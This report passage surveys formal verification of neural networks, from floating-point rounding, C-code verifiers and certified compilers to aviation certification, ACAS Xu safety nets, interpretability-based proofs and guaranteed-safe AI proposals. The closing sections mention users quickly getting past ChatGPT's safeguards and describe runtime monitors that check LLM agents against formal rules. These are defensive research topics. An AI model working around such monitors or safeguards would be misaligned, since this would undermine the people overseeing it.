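The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, and it disappears in 64-bit arithmetic. The new test also rejected every proof that the searches had refuted. ERAN, an older verifier that can allow for rounding, did far worse in its standard 32-bit setting, although the two tools measure changes to the image differently. Its certified accuracy was 90.5% on digits but at most 0.02% on the other three sets.

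Murray proved the method correct with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The experiments used a separate Python version that was not proved correct. The method also assumes that the processor rounds the result of each operation separately in the standard way, which many accelerators don't do.

### Verifying the C code

Another option is to verify the program instead of the network. Software verifiers analyse code and can account for its order of operations and its rounding. To test how well they handle neural networks, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs. Each program contains a specification, and 450 of the programs satisfy theirs.

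The programs range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues used tools designed for microcontrollers to turn the networks into C. They established the right answers in three ways:

- For mathematical functions, activation functions and networks with one input, they tried every relevant 32-bit number.
- They designed other programs so that the answer was known in advance, for example by encoding logical formulas that they knew could or couldn't be true.
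- For networks from the verifier competition, they ran known counterexamples through the C code and dropped two specifications whose counterexamples no longer worked. For the 125 specifications thought to hold, they relied on verifiers that assume exact arithmetic.

Eight software verifiers then had 15 minutes of processor time for each program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
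| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, which engineers can often expose by running the program on the reported input. The other ten are more dangerous because PeSCo reported faulty programs as safe. ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified, with its competition settings.

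Many false alarms came from functions such as the exponential, whose exact results depend on the C library. When Manino and colleagues added a library's source code to the programs that call such functions, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on those programs disappeared, and almost no correct ones were lost. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given answers for almost none of these programs before, now gave mostly wrong answers.

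Network size is the main obstacle. The reinforcement learning controllers have only a few hundred neurons, but CBMC settled just 80 of the 296 programs based on them, and no other tool settled any. Progress has also been uneven. ESBMC's 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

### From the network's description to machine code

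If engineers can't get a complete proof about the code, they can make each translation step easier to check. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool of the same name for safety-critical systems, which generates C code from a detailed description of a trained network. According to ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse, the project first defined each type of layer as a mathematical function. Engineers can then trace each part of the code back to a layer, and a separate tool can calculate an upper limit on the code's running time.

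*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) spreads a neural network's computation over several processor cores. The generator fixes the schedule in advance and keeps the sequential code for each layer. This should keep the order of additions fixed, which Szász and colleagues consider a great advantage for verification. But ACETONE's outputs are only "very close" to those of the software that trained the network, so a proof about the exact network still needs a bound on the rounding error.

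A second program can check the code generator's output. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes this approach for the control systems of nuclear power plants, which don't use neural networks. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, and a generator turns it into C. A checker that shares no code with the generator then confirms that the C program has the same blocks and connections as the diagram and runs each block after those it depends on. A neural network's layers also form such a diagram, so a similar check could work for them if it compared the weights too.

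A compiler must then translate the C program into machine code, and ordinary compilers sometimes introduce errors. One project that tested C compilers with random programs reported over 325 bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that, if it produces code without reporting an error, the code behaves as the C program allows. Any safety specification proved for every run of the C program then holds for the compiled code too.

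About 10% of the CompCert compiler has no proof, and neither do the external programs that assemble and link the final file. The theorem also doesn't cover running time or memory use. Berard and Kreckel found that their generated code relied heavily on an unproven routine for copying memory, so they wrote a replacement with a proof. Code compiled with CompCert typically runs about 10% slower than code from a common compiler with basic optimisation, and the gap is wider for matrix calculations, which make up most of a neural network's computation. CompCert targets general-purpose processors, not graphics processors or neural accelerators.

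CompCert is already in industrial use. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* announces that the compiler qualified in early 2026 for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. Proofs about compilers may also become easier to adapt. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents helped move CompCert to a different proof assistant in six weeks.

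CompCert preserves the behaviour of the C program, including its rounding, so if that rounding makes a network violate its specification, the compiled code will violate it too.

### Checking the verifier's answer

The verifier may contain mistakes, so it helps if a simpler program can check its proofs, as one can for binarised networks. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) cites work by Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz on producing such proofs for neural networks more generally.

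In the |x| example, the two neurons' outputs have the upper bounds y₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and y₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2, while a violation would require y₁ + y₂ > 1.5. A checkable proof only has to list the two upper bounds and a multiplier for each, which is 1 here. The checker adds the bounds using exact fractions and gets y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, which contradicts y₁ + y₂ > 1.5. It must also check that both bounds follow from the network's weights. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the proof needs a similar list for each case.

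Such a checker can catch a programming or rounding error in the verifier. But if the proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, passing the check doesn't rule out rounding errors on the device.

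## What do certification authorities ask for, and does a simpler model help?

Certification is an authority's approval of a product, and a mathematical proof is only one kind of evidence for it. Aviation is a well-documented case, because regulators and manufacturers have spent years trying to fit neural networks into existing rules. It also produced ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system whose small networks many verification researchers use to test their methods. Engineers built these networks to replace a table that was too large for aircraft computers.

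### What DO-178C asks of software

Manufacturers normally follow the DO-178C standard for software on aircraft. Developers write down what the software must do, break these requirements into more detailed ones, and trace every piece of code to the requirement it serves. They test the program against the requirements and measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

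The amount of work depends on the design assurance level, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

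In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why a trained network fits this scheme badly. Its behaviour comes from data instead of written requirements, so nobody can trace a weight to a requirement. Coverage also provides little information, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can reach 100%.

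Suppose training a network to compute |x| goes wrong and produces ReLU(x) + ReLU(−3x). A test at x = 1 gives the right answer, 1. One neuron receives a positive number and the other a negative one, so this test runs both branches of the ReLU code. Coverage is complete, but at x = −1 the network outputs 3 instead of 1.

Converting the network into a decision tree would expose the fault. The tree's code has one branch that returns x and another that returns −3x, so full coverage requires a test with a negative x, and any such test gives a wrong answer. Engineers could also trace each branch to a requirement. This works only if the tree is small.

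SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* collects such concerns as the starting point for a new standard. The CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* also treats the existing specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects. Most of the new rules are still drafts:

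| Document | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed in June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025, replies to comments pending in September 2026 | General requirements for trustworthy AI |
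| ARP6983/ED-324 | Under development in June 2026 | Industry standard for supervised learning, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Principles for approving AI step by step |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 | Use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks |

EASA's proposal responds to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual fields of aviation. EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August.

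The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing one standard with two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a target date of June 2026. In June 2026, EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The draft excludes models that keep learning in service. Developers also can't use it if their safety analysis calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has a similar limit for now.

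The FAA also wants to begin with models that stay fixed after training and with functions whose failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A compact neural network replaces a slow algorithm that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The function is at level D, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations.

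### Proofs and compression in the rules

ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals directly with formal methods. ISO/IEC (2025) lists the safety standards for cars (ISO 26262), industrial electronics (IEC 61508) and railways (EN 50128) as recommending formal verification for safety-critical software. EASA is less definite. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it is exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives, alongside automatically generated tests and monitors that watch a network in operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without prescribing the tools or methods for meeting them.

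LM-06, in Issue 02 of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is the objective most relevant to simplification. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, developers must document every transformation between the trained model and the one that runs on the aircraft, and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. Pruning, quantisation and code generation are all such transformations. A residual bound would be strong evidence that behaviour hasn't degraded, while a comparison of average accuracy could miss thousands of changed answers. A later change of processor or software also requires a new analysis of its effects, which makes sense because rounding can differ between devices.

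EASA (2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If authorities applied the same principle to verifiers, engineers could use a fast, complicated verifier without approval as long as a small, trusted program checked its proofs.

### ACAS Xu: from table to networks

ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft one of five pieces of advice about a nearby aircraft: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers modeled encounters as a Markov decision process, which represents choices whose results are partly random. Solving the model scores each piece of advice in each situation, and the system picks the advice with the best score.

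*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores fill hundreds of gigabytes. Keeping about one entry in 180 still leaves a table of over 2 GB. The whole system would need at least 4 GB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the scores, a form of distillation with the table as the teacher. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that the networks took up about 3 MB in total, ran faster than the table, and alerted the aircraft earlier. But alerting earlier means that the networks behave differently from the table, so engineers can't assume that the evidence for the table's safety applies to them.

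That evidence included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue in *Reluplex* (2017) that simulation isn't enough for networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and could fail between the tested ones. They built the verifier Reluplex and used it to check ten specifications. Such a specification might require that the network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

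Proofs about these networks could take many hours. In Elboher and colleagues' tests, even Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, often failed to prove or disprove a property of the networks' collision advice within 20 hours.

Counterexamples needed interpretation as well. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes a search for regions in which one of the ACAS Xu networks should always give the same advice. Experts on the system judged the violations it found to be borderline or short-range cases of little importance. Some violations of local robustness are inevitable because the advice has to change somewhere. Even the original table would fail the test right next to a boundary between "weak left" and "strong left".

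Checking ten specifications about single pieces of advice also establishes little about a whole encounter, because each turn changes the situation that the next piece of advice must handle. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the networks together with the aircraft's motion, working backwards from unsafe states, and found that the combination could fail.

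### Keeping part of the table

In 2021, Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid that uses the networks only where they provably follow the table. Christensen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid.
2. For each box, try to prove that every piece of advice the network can give there is consistent with the table.
3. If the proof fails, store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
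4. In flight, look in the safety net first, and run the network only if the current situation isn't there.

If the verifier can't reach a result for a box, that box also goes into the safety net. An incomplete verifier therefore increases memory use without reducing safety, and engineers don't need to keep retraining the network until it is perfect.

Damour and colleagues tested this on 304,000 boxes. They first used DeepPoly, which propagates linear bounds, then tried Reluplex and another complete verifier on the remaining boxes. Their two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases, and the stored entries took up 162 and 39 kB respectively. But the proofs covered only encounters at the moment of closest approach with both aircraft at fixed speeds, so a complete safety net would be larger. Christensen and colleagues give the networks' sizes as 122 and 218 MB. These sizes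 are hard to reconcile with the 3 MB for the original 45 networks, which were as wide as the smaller of the two designs.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified public systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. Instead of proving anything about boxes, they ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The last row of the table below follows from the number of grid points:

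| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network advice correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |
| All advice in a plain table, one byte per grid point | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB that the full system needs and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for turns and just over one for climbs and descents. But the full system is much richer than their hybrid, which only needs the best advice at each grid point. A plain table of that advice is smaller than either safety net. They estimate that a more compact format would cut the total for climbs and descents to about 20 MiB (one MiB is about 1.05 MB), but packing two pieces of advice into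 each byte would cut the plain table to about 17 MiB.

The networks save no memory in these two systems. They might at full scale, where the designers estimate that each part of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792. But the designers also expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger than the one they built, and nobody has measured how often the networks would be wrong at that scale.

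The guarantee is also narrower than in the 2021 design, because it covers only grid points. In flight, the system rounds each situation to the nearest grid point. The grid for turns has steps of 9 degrees in direction and up to 8,000 feet in distance, so the advice may be for an aircraft up to 4.5 degrees and 4,000 feet away from the real one. The original system interpolates between table entries instead.

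Within this limit, checking every grid point is a strong method. Christensen and colleagues argue that it satisfies three important EASA objectives. One is to bound how much worse a model performs on new inputs, and the others are to verify the trained and the deployed model against the requirements. A new input can't cause an error if the system has been right on every input it can receive. At the reported speeds of 20 and 46 microseconds per answer on a workstation, one pass over both grids would take about half an hour. Engineers would have to repeat the check with the aircraft's own processor and software, since rounding could change the advice.

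### What a simpler model can't provide

A small model is easier to fit into memory, and its running time is easier to bound because a feedforward network can do the same calculations for every input. Some projects have explicit requirements for both. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an industrial detector, developed partly according to the draft ARP6983, whose designers had to choose a network that met limits on memory and delay. A small model also makes proofs more practical, and a small decision tree can restore traceability and meaningful coverage.

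Using a simpler model doesn't lower the assurance level, which depends on what happens if the function fails. Christensen and colleagues warn that wrong advice from a collision-avoidance system could be catastrophic. If a safety analysis puts the function at level A or B, the draft standard can't be used for it, even if the network is small and the proof is complete.

A simpler model doesn't supply a specification either. ACAS Xu is unusual because its table defines the right answer at every grid point, so engineers can compare the networks with it automatically. For a network that detects runways in camera images, no table lists the right answer for every image, and nobody can write "this picture contains a runway" as a set of inequalities over pixels. A verifier can prove local robustness for particular pictures, but that covers only part of what the network has to do. *White Paper Machine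 Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats specifying a network's task as a separate challenge from verifying the network.

The same white paper lists data quality and representativeness as another challenge. EASA's proposal would require organisations to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to ensure that the training and test data represent them, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Pruning a network or turning it into a tree does not fill gaps in its data, such as a lack of snowy images in a runway detector's training set.

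Even the ACAS Xu table can be wrong, because it depends on a model of aircraft encounters. If that model underestimates how sharply other aircraft turn, a network that matches the table perfectly will reproduce the error. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore requires developers to show that the formal model used in a proof is valid, including its assumptions about the operating environment. The evidence has to come from flight data, expert review and tests, because a verifier does not check those assumptions.

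Simplifying a model also creates work, since objective LM-06 calls for evidence about every transformation. Engineers can avoid some of this work by training a small model from the start, if it is accurate enough. They then don't have to show that it preserves the behaviour of a larger network, and can concentrate on evidence about the model that will be used in flight.

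## Can large models be simplified enough to verify?

The ACAS Xu networks are small, and a table defines their correct outputs. Large language models have neither advantage. VGG16, the largest network in the 2026 verifier competition, has 138 million parameters. The competition's vision transformers are closer in design to language models but have at most 76,000 parameters. A language model with 9 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, is 65 times as large as VGG16 and over 100,000 times as large as those transformers. Low-bit weights reduce the memory such a model needs, but not its number of neurons.

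The number of possible inputs is also a problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case.

Even an infinitely fast verifier would need a specification of what to check. Local robustness only requires an image's predicted class to stay the same when the image changes slightly. For a chatbot, the requirement might be that its advice never leads to an injury, which depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. Nobody knows how to write that as a condition on the model's outputs. Banning certain phrases is easy to specify, but the model could give the same advice in other words.

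### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and then deploying ordinary code instead of the networks. Their plan has four steps:

1. Train a network to discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task requires.
2. Write a specification. People stay in charge of this step, with help from AI.
3. Produce code that does the network's job.
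4. Prove that the code meets the specification.

In step 3, a language model could write the code directly, or another AI system could work it out from the trained network. The second approach relies on mechanistic interpretability, research into how a network's weights and neurons produce its answers. MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python, is an early example. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which an automated method extracted Python code for addition from a network. A proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

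In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the code comes with a proof, and secure hardware won't run code without a valid proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it. They cite a proof checker written in only 300 lines of Python. Users therefore don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the code and the proof.

Since the code runs in place of the network, the proof holds even if the two differ. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think networks are better than ordinary code at learning but not at running what they have learned. This assumes a compact algorithm exists. Addition has one, but a language model also depends on a huge number of facts, associations and exceptions. Code that stored these as billions of constants might be no easier to verify than the network.

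Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider programme that doesn't depend on extracting code. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

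A safety guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such a guarantee. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

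### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that a proof covers a mathematical description, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but this didn't prove that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis, software causes about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

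Dickson considers the world model especially unrealistic for the most serious threats, because they involve people. Predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone could require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with such models. Buyers would also struggle to confirm that a machine matches the one described in its proof. Rounding causes a similar mismatch even for small networks.

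A reader commenting on Dickson's essay replies that the actual proposals are narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with precise problems, such as proving that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

Another possible reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't need to verify arbitrary software. This works well for a program's own behaviour, such as never running two motors in opposite directions, but less well for its effects on other systems. To prove that a program's messages never trigger an unknown fault in someone else's server, engineers would need an accurate model of that server. These replies make a good case for proofs about access controls and other infrastructure, but they don't show how to prove that a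 general-purpose assistant is harmless.

The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified software produced by AI tools couldn't compete commercially with generally capable AI, though its speaker welcomes such tools. The strength of this objection depends on how much ability a model loses when researchers make it simple enough to understand and verify. So far, the evidence about that loss comes from small models.

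### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a different random seed, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Transformers use attention, a weighted average of information from different positions in the input, with weights that depend on the input, and these models had a single attention layer.

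The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, and then copy what they attend to. If the input is 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention.

Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. Each proof combines a calculation with a theorem. The calculation uses one model's weights to produce a minimum accuracy, and the theorem guarantees that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. Most of the proof's length comes from the calculation, so they measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

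| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound groups of these inputs together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' true accuracy is 99.9% in every row, but shorter proofs guarantee a lower minimum. The 34-million-operation proof relies on a property of attention. To cover the input 5, 9, 20, 7, it checks simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 20, 7 and 9, 9, 20, 7, which keep the largest and last numbers and use at most one other number. Because of that property, if the model is right on all of these simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original.

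The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they take the worst case for different parts of the model separately. Suppose a score is the sum of y and z − y, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum equals z, so its minimum is 0. Bounding the two terms separately gives a lower bound of 0 + (−10) = −10, which would require y to be 0 and 10 at once. The interval arithmetic bound on |x| was loose for the same reason.

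Gross and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the second term over z, which gives 0.5 − y and leaves a remainder of z − 0.5. Adding the average to the first term gives 0.5, and the remainder is at least −0.5, so the bound is exactly 0. This raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The method works less well when an explanation leaves out many small details. Gross and colleagues tried replacing several of a model's matrices with simpler ones. To prove a limit on the total error, they had to assume that the individual errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

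*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explores a way to automate such proofs and applies it to a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activity in all the network's layers as a combination of shared features. If Kₗ is the Lipschitz constant of layer l, the difference between the network's activity and this description is at most

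εₗ = Kₗ·εₗ₋₁ + the new error at layer l.

As in pruned networks, later layers can greatly magnify early errors. In the experiments, the bounds were informative for individual layers but not for the whole model.

Other methods prove more limited claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether the same parts of an input keep receiving the most attention throughout a range of small changes. Some researchers use verifiers to find parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network over a range of inputs. But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that both this approach and compact proofs currently work only on small models.

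### Training transformers to have simple circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train transformers to be easier to understand from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights they keep, until only about one in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models.

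The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every node outside the circuit fixed at its average value. A node is a neuron or a channel that carries values between parts of the model, and an edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes.

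The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, determines whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. This suggested that a very long list could cause errors by diluting the average. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists made the full model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

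On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

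Limiting neuron activity instead of weights can also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active at a time. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. This model is also small, with five layers, and was trained on children's stories.

Finding a circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the full model performs it the same way. The main components of Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine. The remaining edges could matter for other inputs.

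Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that the search can produce circuits for behaviour the model doesn't have. One nonsense task was to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while a sensible task with pronouns needed about ten.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used to find the circuit always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases. Drori fixed unused nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made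 them less faithful.

### Programs extracted from transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turn small transformers into programs in a variant of RASP, a language whose operations resemble attention. The translation is exact if the step that rescales values between layers is linear, but the program's size can grow exponentially with the transformer's. They therefore remove parts that seem unimportant and accept the shorter program if it gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of test inputs.

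This often produced readable programs for tasks such as copying text or finding the most common symbol. It failed on transformers that didn't work reliably on inputs longer than those in training. As with decision trees, the exact conversion can be too large to use, and the short version has no proof that it matches the original.

Jiang and colleagues verify programs in a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count symbols. For example, a program can check whether brackets balance by confirming that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. They translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has verification tools. These tools can prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same strings, whatever their length. Each test case took at most 300 seconds, including the time to learn the program.

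However, Jiang and colleagues learn their programs from examples instead of extracting them from a transformer. The two methods might be combined, because Huang, Bakalova and colleagues prove that a restricted form of their language is equivalent to C-RASP when intermediate values are rounded. A tool could then verify an extracted program that meets those restrictions, but the proof would not cover the transformer itself.

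### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems can now write long formal proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in this skill, and that formalising results in proof assistants such as Lean is becoming routine in some research communities.

Language models are well suited to this work because a checker can reject their mistakes. To prove that a loop adds up a list correctly, a verifier may need an invariant, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. For this loop, the invariant would be that the total after i steps equals the sum of the first i numbers. A language model can propose many invariants, and checking a wrong one wastes only some computing time.

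AI could also reduce the work of explaining networks. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they examined closely. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead had a language model write short Python functions that predict when a single weight affects a model's output, then tested the functions on new text. About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. The functions describe when a weight matters but not everything it does, so together they don't yet form a replacement program.

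Another option is to write proofs about the network directly, without first turning it into a program. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean. The system can represent limited-precision arithmetic and check certificates based on bound propagation. AI-written proofs could use such a system, but they would still need tight bounds.

Better provers make proofs easier to find, but some proofs are inherently long. For the largest-number task, understanding the models cut the calculation from 141 trillion operations to 34 million. An AI prover may discover structure that people have missed in a large model, but it can't create comparable structure if the model has none. The model could instead depend on billions of details that no short explanation covers.

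A proof checker cannot check whether a specification expresses what people want. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof would be valid. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

AI can help write specifications, but its mistakes may be hard to notice. *LiveFMBench* (2026) warns that a generated specification can look plausible yet invalidate the verification by omitting a condition. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), the effort of writing specifications still limits the use of formal verification, and standard tools offer little help in judging whether a specification matches its author's intent.

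For AI agents that carry out tasks, checking individual actions may be more practical than verifying the whole model. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an AI system could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the system itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check an agent against formal rules as it runs, adding only milliseconds per rule. A rule might block any payment above $1,000 that a person hasn't approved. Such a rule is easy to state and check, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making an unwise payment of $900.
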